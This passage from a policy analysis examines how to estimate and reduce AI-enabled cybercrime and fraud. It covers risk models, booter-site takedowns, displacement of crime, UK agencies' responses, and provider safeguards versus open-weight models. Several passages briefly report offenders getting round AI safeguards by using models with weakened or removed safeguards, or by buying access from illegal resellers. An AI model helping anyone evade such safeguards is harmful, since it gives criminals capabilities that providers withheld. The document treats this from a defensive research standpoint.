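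The risk model also leaves out worms that change their own code after release. That gap may be growing. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) describes a worm that uses AI to look for whatever flaw each target has.

### Networks and thresholds

AI companies need to decide how much risk is too much. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, most of their current thresholds are yes-or-no limits on capability that use vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift and include no probabilities. The Berkeley researchers propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probabilities for each item depend on the items leading to it.

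Their example is phishing, with factors such as the message's credibility, the type of attacker, the detection rate and how fast defenders adapt. They do not fill in the probabilities, but a small invented network shows how the method works. Suppose 40% of scam messages are convincing, and victims pay after 10% of convincing messages and 2% of the others. The overall success rate is 5.2%. If AI makes 80% of messages convincing, the rate rises to 8.4%.

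Analysts can also reason backwards from successful scams to the messages that began them. Before AI, convincing messages accounted for 4 of the 5.2 percentage points, so about 77% of successful scams began with one, although only 40% of all messages were convincing. A criminologist who studied only successful scams would therefore overestimate how well scammers usually write.

SaferAI's risk model is technically a Bayesian network too, but a restricted one. It can calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, but not how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another. The Berkeley proposal is more flexible and needs more data, which are often missing. The Berkeley researchers also warn that commercial bias in security companies' reports could distort the probabilities.

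Even a perfect network would not show where to set the threshold. Halstead and Righetti note that California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. A worm as damaging as NotPetya would be far above the first figure and far below the second.

### What attackers choose to do

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that evaluators often treat an AI model's success on a test as direct evidence of risk. A test shows something an attacker could do and gives a partial idea of how often it might work. Evaluators also need to know whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they would do with it. Adoption depends on whether the model cuts costs, reaches more victims, is easy to use and helps avoid detection.

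The main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models make fluent emails easy to write and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If the supply of free web addresses limited the number of attacks more than the writing did, better writing would do little to increase that number.

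Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing an email is would then measure the wrong thing.

These figures do not show that AI was useless to phishers. It may have improved the success rate without increasing the number of attacks, or criminals may have adopted it slowly. The data also end in 2024, when AI models were much weaker.

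In their own test, Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked three AI models from 2024 or earlier 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and got between 33% and 55% of all the questions right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers helped people who already had some knowledge use existing methods a little faster. That judgement was based on chatbots and would need revisiting for agents that carry out the work.

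Swanda is also one of the researchers behind the SaferAI risk model, which addresses part of this criticism. It estimates the number of offenders, the number of attempts and the damage, as well as the chance of success. But it assumes that every offender has fully adopted AI. It measures victims' losses in dollars but has no separate term for attackers' costs or profits, so it cannot show whether an attack would be profitable. Estimators may have considered profits when estimating the number of attempts, but readers cannot see how this affected their estimates.

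Halstead and Righetti account for motives directly through willingness, but they have little evidence for it beyond past worms. The Berkeley network could include both motives and costs once someone supplies the probabilities. Google's survey of working days could be a starting point for the costs.

### Forecasts and events

All these results depend heavily on judgement. SaferAI's baseline draws on incident reports and crime statistics, but these contain little about the failed attacks needed to calculate a success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that no objective data connect benchmark scores to uplift. In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti set the damage per attack themselves, at between $1 billion and $150 billion. They also gave respondents a shortened draft of their report before asking for estimates. The draft left out their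 own probabilities, but it may still have influenced what respondents regarded as the bottleneck.

Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose each of SaferAI's four factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about nine (3 to the power of √4). If all four factors are overestimated by a factor of three, the result is 81 times too high. Ratios between two conditions are more reliable than totals in dollars, because an error that changes both conditions by the same factor cancels out.

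None of the three projects has checked a forecast of harm against what happened. The Berkeley researchers suggest testing whether a network would have predicted a known attack from the evidence available beforehand, but have not done so.

The worm forecasts for 2026 will be hard to score even after the year ends. One set assumes that AI stopped improving in 2025, but it kept improving. The other assumes that AI with the specified ability was freely available without safeguards, and Halstead and Righetti did not think this condition had been met when they wrote. A year without a major worm would also prove little, because a 41% forecast implies a 59% chance of no such worm.

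The forecasts of AI's abilities have fared badly. According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the elite exploit threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. (The chapter on the first survey wave gives 2032 and 2030.) Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative and think it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would reach the threshold. The error was about timing, and the respondents' views on how much damage would follow could still be right.

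Some estimates could be tested without waiting for a disaster. Before the next uplift trial, researchers could ask experts to estimate a range for the share of novices who will complete each stage with and without AI. SaferAI already asks people how confident they are in their ranges as part of its method. If experts are 80% sure of each range, about four in five of the trial's results should fall inside the ranges.

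## Evidence on where to intervene

Even a perfect forecast of how much AI helps at each stage would not be enough to decide where to intervene. Defenders may have little influence over the stage that AI makes easiest, and a crime can still fail at a stage that AI barely affects.

Take an invented fraud gang that needs two things to complete a fraud: a victim who is ready to pay and a money mule who can receive the payment. The number of frauds it completes in a month is the smaller of the two numbers:

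| Situation | Victims ready to pay | Payments the mules can handle | Completed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Before AI, with a quarter of mule capacity gone | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| With AI | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| With AI, after filters block half the messages | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| With AI, with half of mule capacity gone | 60 | 10 | 10 |

AI quadruples the number of willing victims, but the gang completes only five more frauds because it runs out of money mules. Blocking half its messages then doesn't reduce the number of frauds, while halving its mule capacity cuts the number in half. Although AI helps the gang only with contacting victims, it makes the payment stage a better place to intervene.

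A good intervention point is one that many crimes depend on and that offenders can't replace quickly or cheaply. A gang that loses its money mules, for example, might recruit more. The intervention must also leave lawful users mostly undisturbed. A bank could prevent a great deal of fraud by refusing every transfer, but this would also block its lawful customers' payments.

### The payment stage of the spam trade

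*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined how easily the trade behind spam email could replace what it needed at each stage. The paper divided the trade into advertising, "click support" (the web addresses and servers that bring a customer to the shop) and "realization" (payment and delivery). Most spammers only advertised, typically for a 30 to 50% commission from an online store that arranged the rest. One order for pills involved servers in China, Brazil and Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in India.

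The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. Some of the links came from software they had captured from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam. They visited the advertised sites, worked out which shops belonged to the same business, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the money. The links contained more than 17 million different domains, although one botnet accounted for 13.6 million of them. Yet a few banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica luxury goods and software that the spam advertised.

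Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) locates the three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. Most commercial anti-spam products focused on email delivery, where spammers had many alternatives. According to Discover's *How to stop spammers*, the researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' bank accounts. Similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling, but the proposal raised concerns about civil liberties.

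*Click Trajectories* measured how concentrated the payments were but did not test what would happen if the banks stopped accepting them. Spammers rarely changed banks, perhaps because new ones were hard to find, or perhaps only because nobody had forced them to look. Virus Bulletin warned that closing the three banks would not necessarily end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. A follow-up, *Priceless role of payments in abuse* (2012), therefore tracked banking relationships in the counterfeit medicine and software trades over two years, which can show how merchants change banks in a way that the three months of data in *Click Trajectories* could not.

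Fraud may not have the same weak point. The spam shops sold real goods to people who wanted to pay by card, so they needed a bank that would process those payments. A romance scammer can ask for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency and use a different money mule for each victim. The spam research gives investigators a good reason to measure how concentrated the payment stage is in AI-enabled fraud, but it doesn't show that those payments would also depend on three banks.

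### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

Some of the best evidence on disrupting cybercrime comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Teenagers have used booters to interrupt online exams and disconnect opponents from games. Booters resemble AI tools in that they supply a skill their customers lack.

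In December 2018, American authorities and their partners seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter soon reopened at a new address. A separate evaluation (Collier and colleagues, 2019) also found that attacks fell for a few weeks.

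Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the campaign using four sets of attack records. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, which could have biased them in the campaign's favour, but they did not judge it very favourably.

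They used an interrupted time series, a method that projects the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward and compares the projection with what happened after the intervention. In their regression, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*ᵇ. The first wave's coefficient in the first dataset is −0.4991, and *e* to that power is about 0.61, so attacks were 39% below the expected level. The same conversion gives the other estimates:

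| Attack records | Approximate weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout (the type booters commonly use) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own published counts | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

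Vu and colleagues report an overall fall in attacks of 20 to 40%, lasting at most about six weeks. A fall of that size for six weeks would reduce a year's attacks by roughly 2 to 5%. The second wave had no statistically significant effect. Three of the datasets show no meaningful fall, and the AmpPot estimate is a 33% fall, with an interval from a 58% fall to a 9% rise.

Even the estimate of the first wave's effect may be too high. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and the Hopscotch and Netscout records show an unexplained dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no such takedown, that was about as large as the dip a year later. The other two datasets show no significant dip in 2021, so the takedown probably had some effect, but the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound.

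A cheaper measure seems to have had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people in the UK who looked for attack-for-hire services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, and growth resumed soon after the advertisements ended. The other countries act as a comparison group, which the takedown studies lacked. The comparison works only if British customers mostly attack British targets, which may be the case if they are gamers attacking nearby opponents. When other European countries tried similar advertisements, the short-term results were mixed.

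### Where the crime went

After the first wave, 25 of the 48 seized booters came back, typically within a day, but their new sites drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway, which suggests that customers went to other booters or found other ways to attack. Measuring only visits to the returning sites would therefore have overstated the operation's success.

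This is displacement, and its size determines what an intervention achieves. If police close sites that launch 1,000 attacks a week and customers carry out 700 of those attacks through other sites, the real reduction is 300. Offenders can also displace a crime in ways that a count of attacks does not reveal:

- **Supplier.** After the 2018 takedown, a large surviving booter absorbed much of the trade. After the 2022 takedown, small new booters filled the gap.
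- **Payment method.** PayPal closed accounts that booters used, and their revenue fell significantly, but they moved to cryptocurrency.
- **Meeting place.** When the largest hacking forum banned booter advertisements, sellers moved to Discord and Telegram channels.
- **Technique.** When banks and websites began to ask for a second login code, fraudsters started to trick victims into reading the code out, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026).
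- **Country.** The same strategy describes scam compounds in Southeast Asia that relocate to escape crackdowns.

Displacement is rarely complete. Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned, and at least two of their operators tried to sell their code or find freelance work. Forum members also became more afraid of arrest. Vu and colleagues think repeated pressure could turn these attacks from a mass-market crime into one committed by skilled individuals, which they would count as a success.

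AI could undermine that kind of success in two ways. An agent that builds websites would let a seller reopen sooner, and an agent that can attack by itself would let unskilled customers attack without the seller. The records in the evaluation end in 2023, before such agents existed, so neither effect has been measured.

### Who can act at each stage

No single institution controls a whole crime. The table lists the points that each can reach and the closest available evidence of an effect:

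| Who | What they control | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Refusals, account bans, restricted access | Less usable help in tests |
| Software makers | Flaws in programs; login methods | Experience with earlier attacks |
| Email, telephone and online platforms | Contact with victims | Counts of blocked messages and removed accounts |
| Banks and payment firms | Receiving and moving money | The fall in booters' revenue |
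| Police | Offenders, suppliers and websites | The six-week fall in attacks |
| Potential victims | Whether to reply or pay | Case records |

Most of this evidence concerns crime in general, and the tests of AI models assess the quality of the models' answers. None of it measures a reduction in AI-enabled crime.

For AI providers, the tests at least compare models with and without safeguards. AISI writes that the few ready-to-use answers in its fraud study came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. If all 14 models had equal weight, the study's figures imply that the two uncensored models supplied only about 57% of these answers. In that case, AISI's description can be right only if other models with weak safeguards supplied much of the rest. Whether safeguards reduce fraud also depends on what offenders do after a refusal, which the study did not measure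 because it involved no offenders.

There is even less evidence for account bans. Anthropic can say how many accounts it has closed, but usually not what the banned users did next. In the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, members complained that safeguards had become harder to get round, which is indirect evidence for refusals.

Software makers can fix a flaw for all users with one patch, but only if people install it. Installing patches matters more now that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre sees attackers using AI agents against old, familiar weaknesses. Earlier experience is discouraging. Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers remained infected for years after defenders cut off Conficker, one of the largest botnets. Changing how people log in may work better than patching. The Home Office wants wider use of passkeys, which replace passwords and resist phishing because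 the user has no password to give away. An AI-written message asking for a password would then fail, but one asking for a payment could still succeed.

Fraudsters also need a way to reach victims. In 2023, social media, messaging and call platforms featured in 53% of reported cases in which a British victim was tricked into authorising a payment. By the time of the strategy, telephone companies' filters had blocked more than a billion fraudulent texts since 2022, and in November 2026 the Home Office (2026) counted billions of blocked calls and messages. A larger count could mean better filters or more scams. Filters are also weak against messages that are cheap to send. If a filter blocks 90% of a gang's messages, the gang can make up the loss by sending ten times as many. Talos favours limiting how many messages an account can send, which addresses this problem more directly.

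Banks have an advantage because a suspicious payment looks much the same whether a person or a machine persuaded the victim. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised payment scams, and in the first year they returned £173 million, or 88% of the losses the scheme covered. That figure measures compensation after the fraud, but the refund rule may also lead to prevention, because a bank that bears the loss has more reason to delay a doubtful transfer. In the first half of 2025, however, 59% of the £629.3 million that fraudsters stole came from payments the victim never authorised, where a warning to the customer before payment would not help.

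AI may also reach the payment stage. Fraudsters could use faked faces and voices to get into accounts or open new ones, and the Home Office already lists deepfakes among its concerns about account security. The National Crime Agency's *NSA summary 2026*, a national assessment of organised crime, includes money laundering among the activities AI is enabling. In September 2026 the government announced 500 new officers to work against laundering, according to the Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026). Their effect will be hard to judge unless somebody records what launderers charge before and after the officers start work, since a rising price would suggest that laundering had become harder.

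Police mostly publish counts of activity from their operations against fraud. In October 2026, officers and technology companies met in London for a joint operation against fraud from across Africa. The National Crime Agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* reports almost 30 arrests and the removal of 3.7 million online profiles and accounts. Such counts are not enough to show whether an operation reduced crime. Research on booters found that seized sites lost most of their visitors, but attacks recovered. An operation's effect on fraud is harder to measure, because no network of sensors counts frauds every week the way sensors count denial-of-service attacks.

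As for potential victims, the comparison of Dutch business frauds suggested that alert employees were the best protection, but it didn't test this in a trial. The UK is expanding its "Stop! Think Fraud" campaign, and the booter advertisements suggest that it could show the campaign's messages in some regions first and compare those regions with the rest. Training people to notice clumsy writing will probably become less useful as AI improves the writing. A rule that staff must confirm every new bank account by calling a known number doesn't depend on their noticing anything suspicious.

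### The Alan Turing Institute's proposals

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (CETaS, 2025) proposed a way to coordinate these institutions. CETaS is the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and it based the report on four months of interviews and consultation with government, industry and police. The report described criminal use of AI as still at an early stage but accelerating, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams.

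The Alan Turing Institute's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the taskforce would collect data from police forces, map the bottlenecks in criminals' adoption of AI and work with industry to make adoption harder. The bottlenecks in adopting AI, such as finding a model that will produce what criminals ask for, may differ from the bottlenecks in committing the crime. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* adds that the researchers wanted police intelligence to inform the testing of AI models.

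The NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, as Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reported. The response since then has been uneven:

| Proposal | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Crime Taskforce in the NCA | No clear sign of one; a broader Online Crime Centre exists |
| Map of bottlenecks in criminals' adoption of AI | No public map apparent |
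| Central database of misused AI tools | No clear sign |
| Faster adoption of AI by police | Under way |
| Regular NCA assessments of AI misuse | AI appears in the general 2026 assessment |
| Fraud as a priority for the AI Security Institute | First study published in February 2026 |
| Europol working group on AI-enabled crime | No clear sign |

The Online Crime Centre is the closest match to the taskforce. The government gave it £31 million and planned for it to start work in April 2026, with staff from the police, intelligence agencies, banks, telephone companies and technology firms. It is meant to combine their data and coordinate action such as blocking calls, freezing accounts and taking down websites. That range suits crimes that span several institutions' responsibilities, but the centre focuses on online fraud and high-volume cybercrime, with or without AI. The National Crime Agency's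 *NECC annual report 2025-2026* describes a pilot of the centre. It also describes separate data-sharing with banks that produced more than 100 financial intelligence reports for investigators. According to *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud*, the centre will later join up with a new National Police Service.

A general centre may be a better design than a unit that handles only AI cases. If the best place to stop an AI-assisted fraud is the bank transfer, a separate AI unit would duplicate the work of persuading banks to take the same measures. But a general centre could overlook changes in how offenders use AI unless it records AI use in each case.

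IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports plans for a national hub to help police speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for other duties. The Turing researchers had wanted AI used to disrupt criminal networks. A trial in the fraud strategy is closer to that aim, with the Home Office, the NCA and the City of London Police due to test a tool that checks websites for signs of fraud and requests their removal. The tool could shorten the time a fake site stays up, but offenders can replace such sites quickly.

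The AI Security Institute's fraud study matches the proposal for testing, but the Turing report may not have prompted it, because the government had announced the institute's criminal misuse team a month before the report. The institute also says that the government's serious crime experts inform its research, which is roughly the link between intelligence and testing that the researchers asked for.

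### Provider controls and open-weight models

The Turing researchers were already worried in early 2025 that criminals would turn to new Chinese open-weight models with fewer safeguards. Providers can refuse requests, ban users and restrict access only when a model runs on computers they control, so they can't do any of this to someone running a downloaded copy.

Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that limits on access to Claude Mythos no longer matter much, because freely available models are now very useful for orchestrating attacks. It cites a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities out of malicious hands.

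Restricting access to a new model is still useful despite the availability of open-weight models. Open-weight models still trailed the leading closed ones by several months in UK AISI's cyber tests, so a restriction delays criminals' access to the new model's abilities by perhaps half a year, and defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws. The delay helps less against fraud, because older models can already write convincing emails and people's susceptibility to deception can't be patched like a software flaw.

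Controls on hosted models may also affect offenders who don't want the trouble of running their own. The National Cyber Security Centre found that some attackers bought access from illegal resellers, so they still depended on a provider who could cut them off. Governments have fewer options against a downloaded model. A Home Office minister, asked about open-source AI services in November 2025, pointed to existing duties on illegal content and new offences on sexual deepfakes (Parallel Parliament, *Crime*, 2025). Those laws can punish people for what they produce or make a platform remove it, but they don't restore a safeguard that a user has removed from a private copy.

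Nobody has measured how many offenders switch to an open model after a refusal or a ban. Booter customers knew of several sites and moved between them after the seizures, so it seems likely that many offenders would switch. A provider could find out more by introducing a new safeguard in some countries before others, much as the NCA's advertisements reached only the UK. Researchers would then compare reported fraud and attacks in the two groups of countries. Offenders who disguise their location or target victims abroad would make the result less clear, and investigators would need to record whether AI played a part in each case, which they can't always tell.
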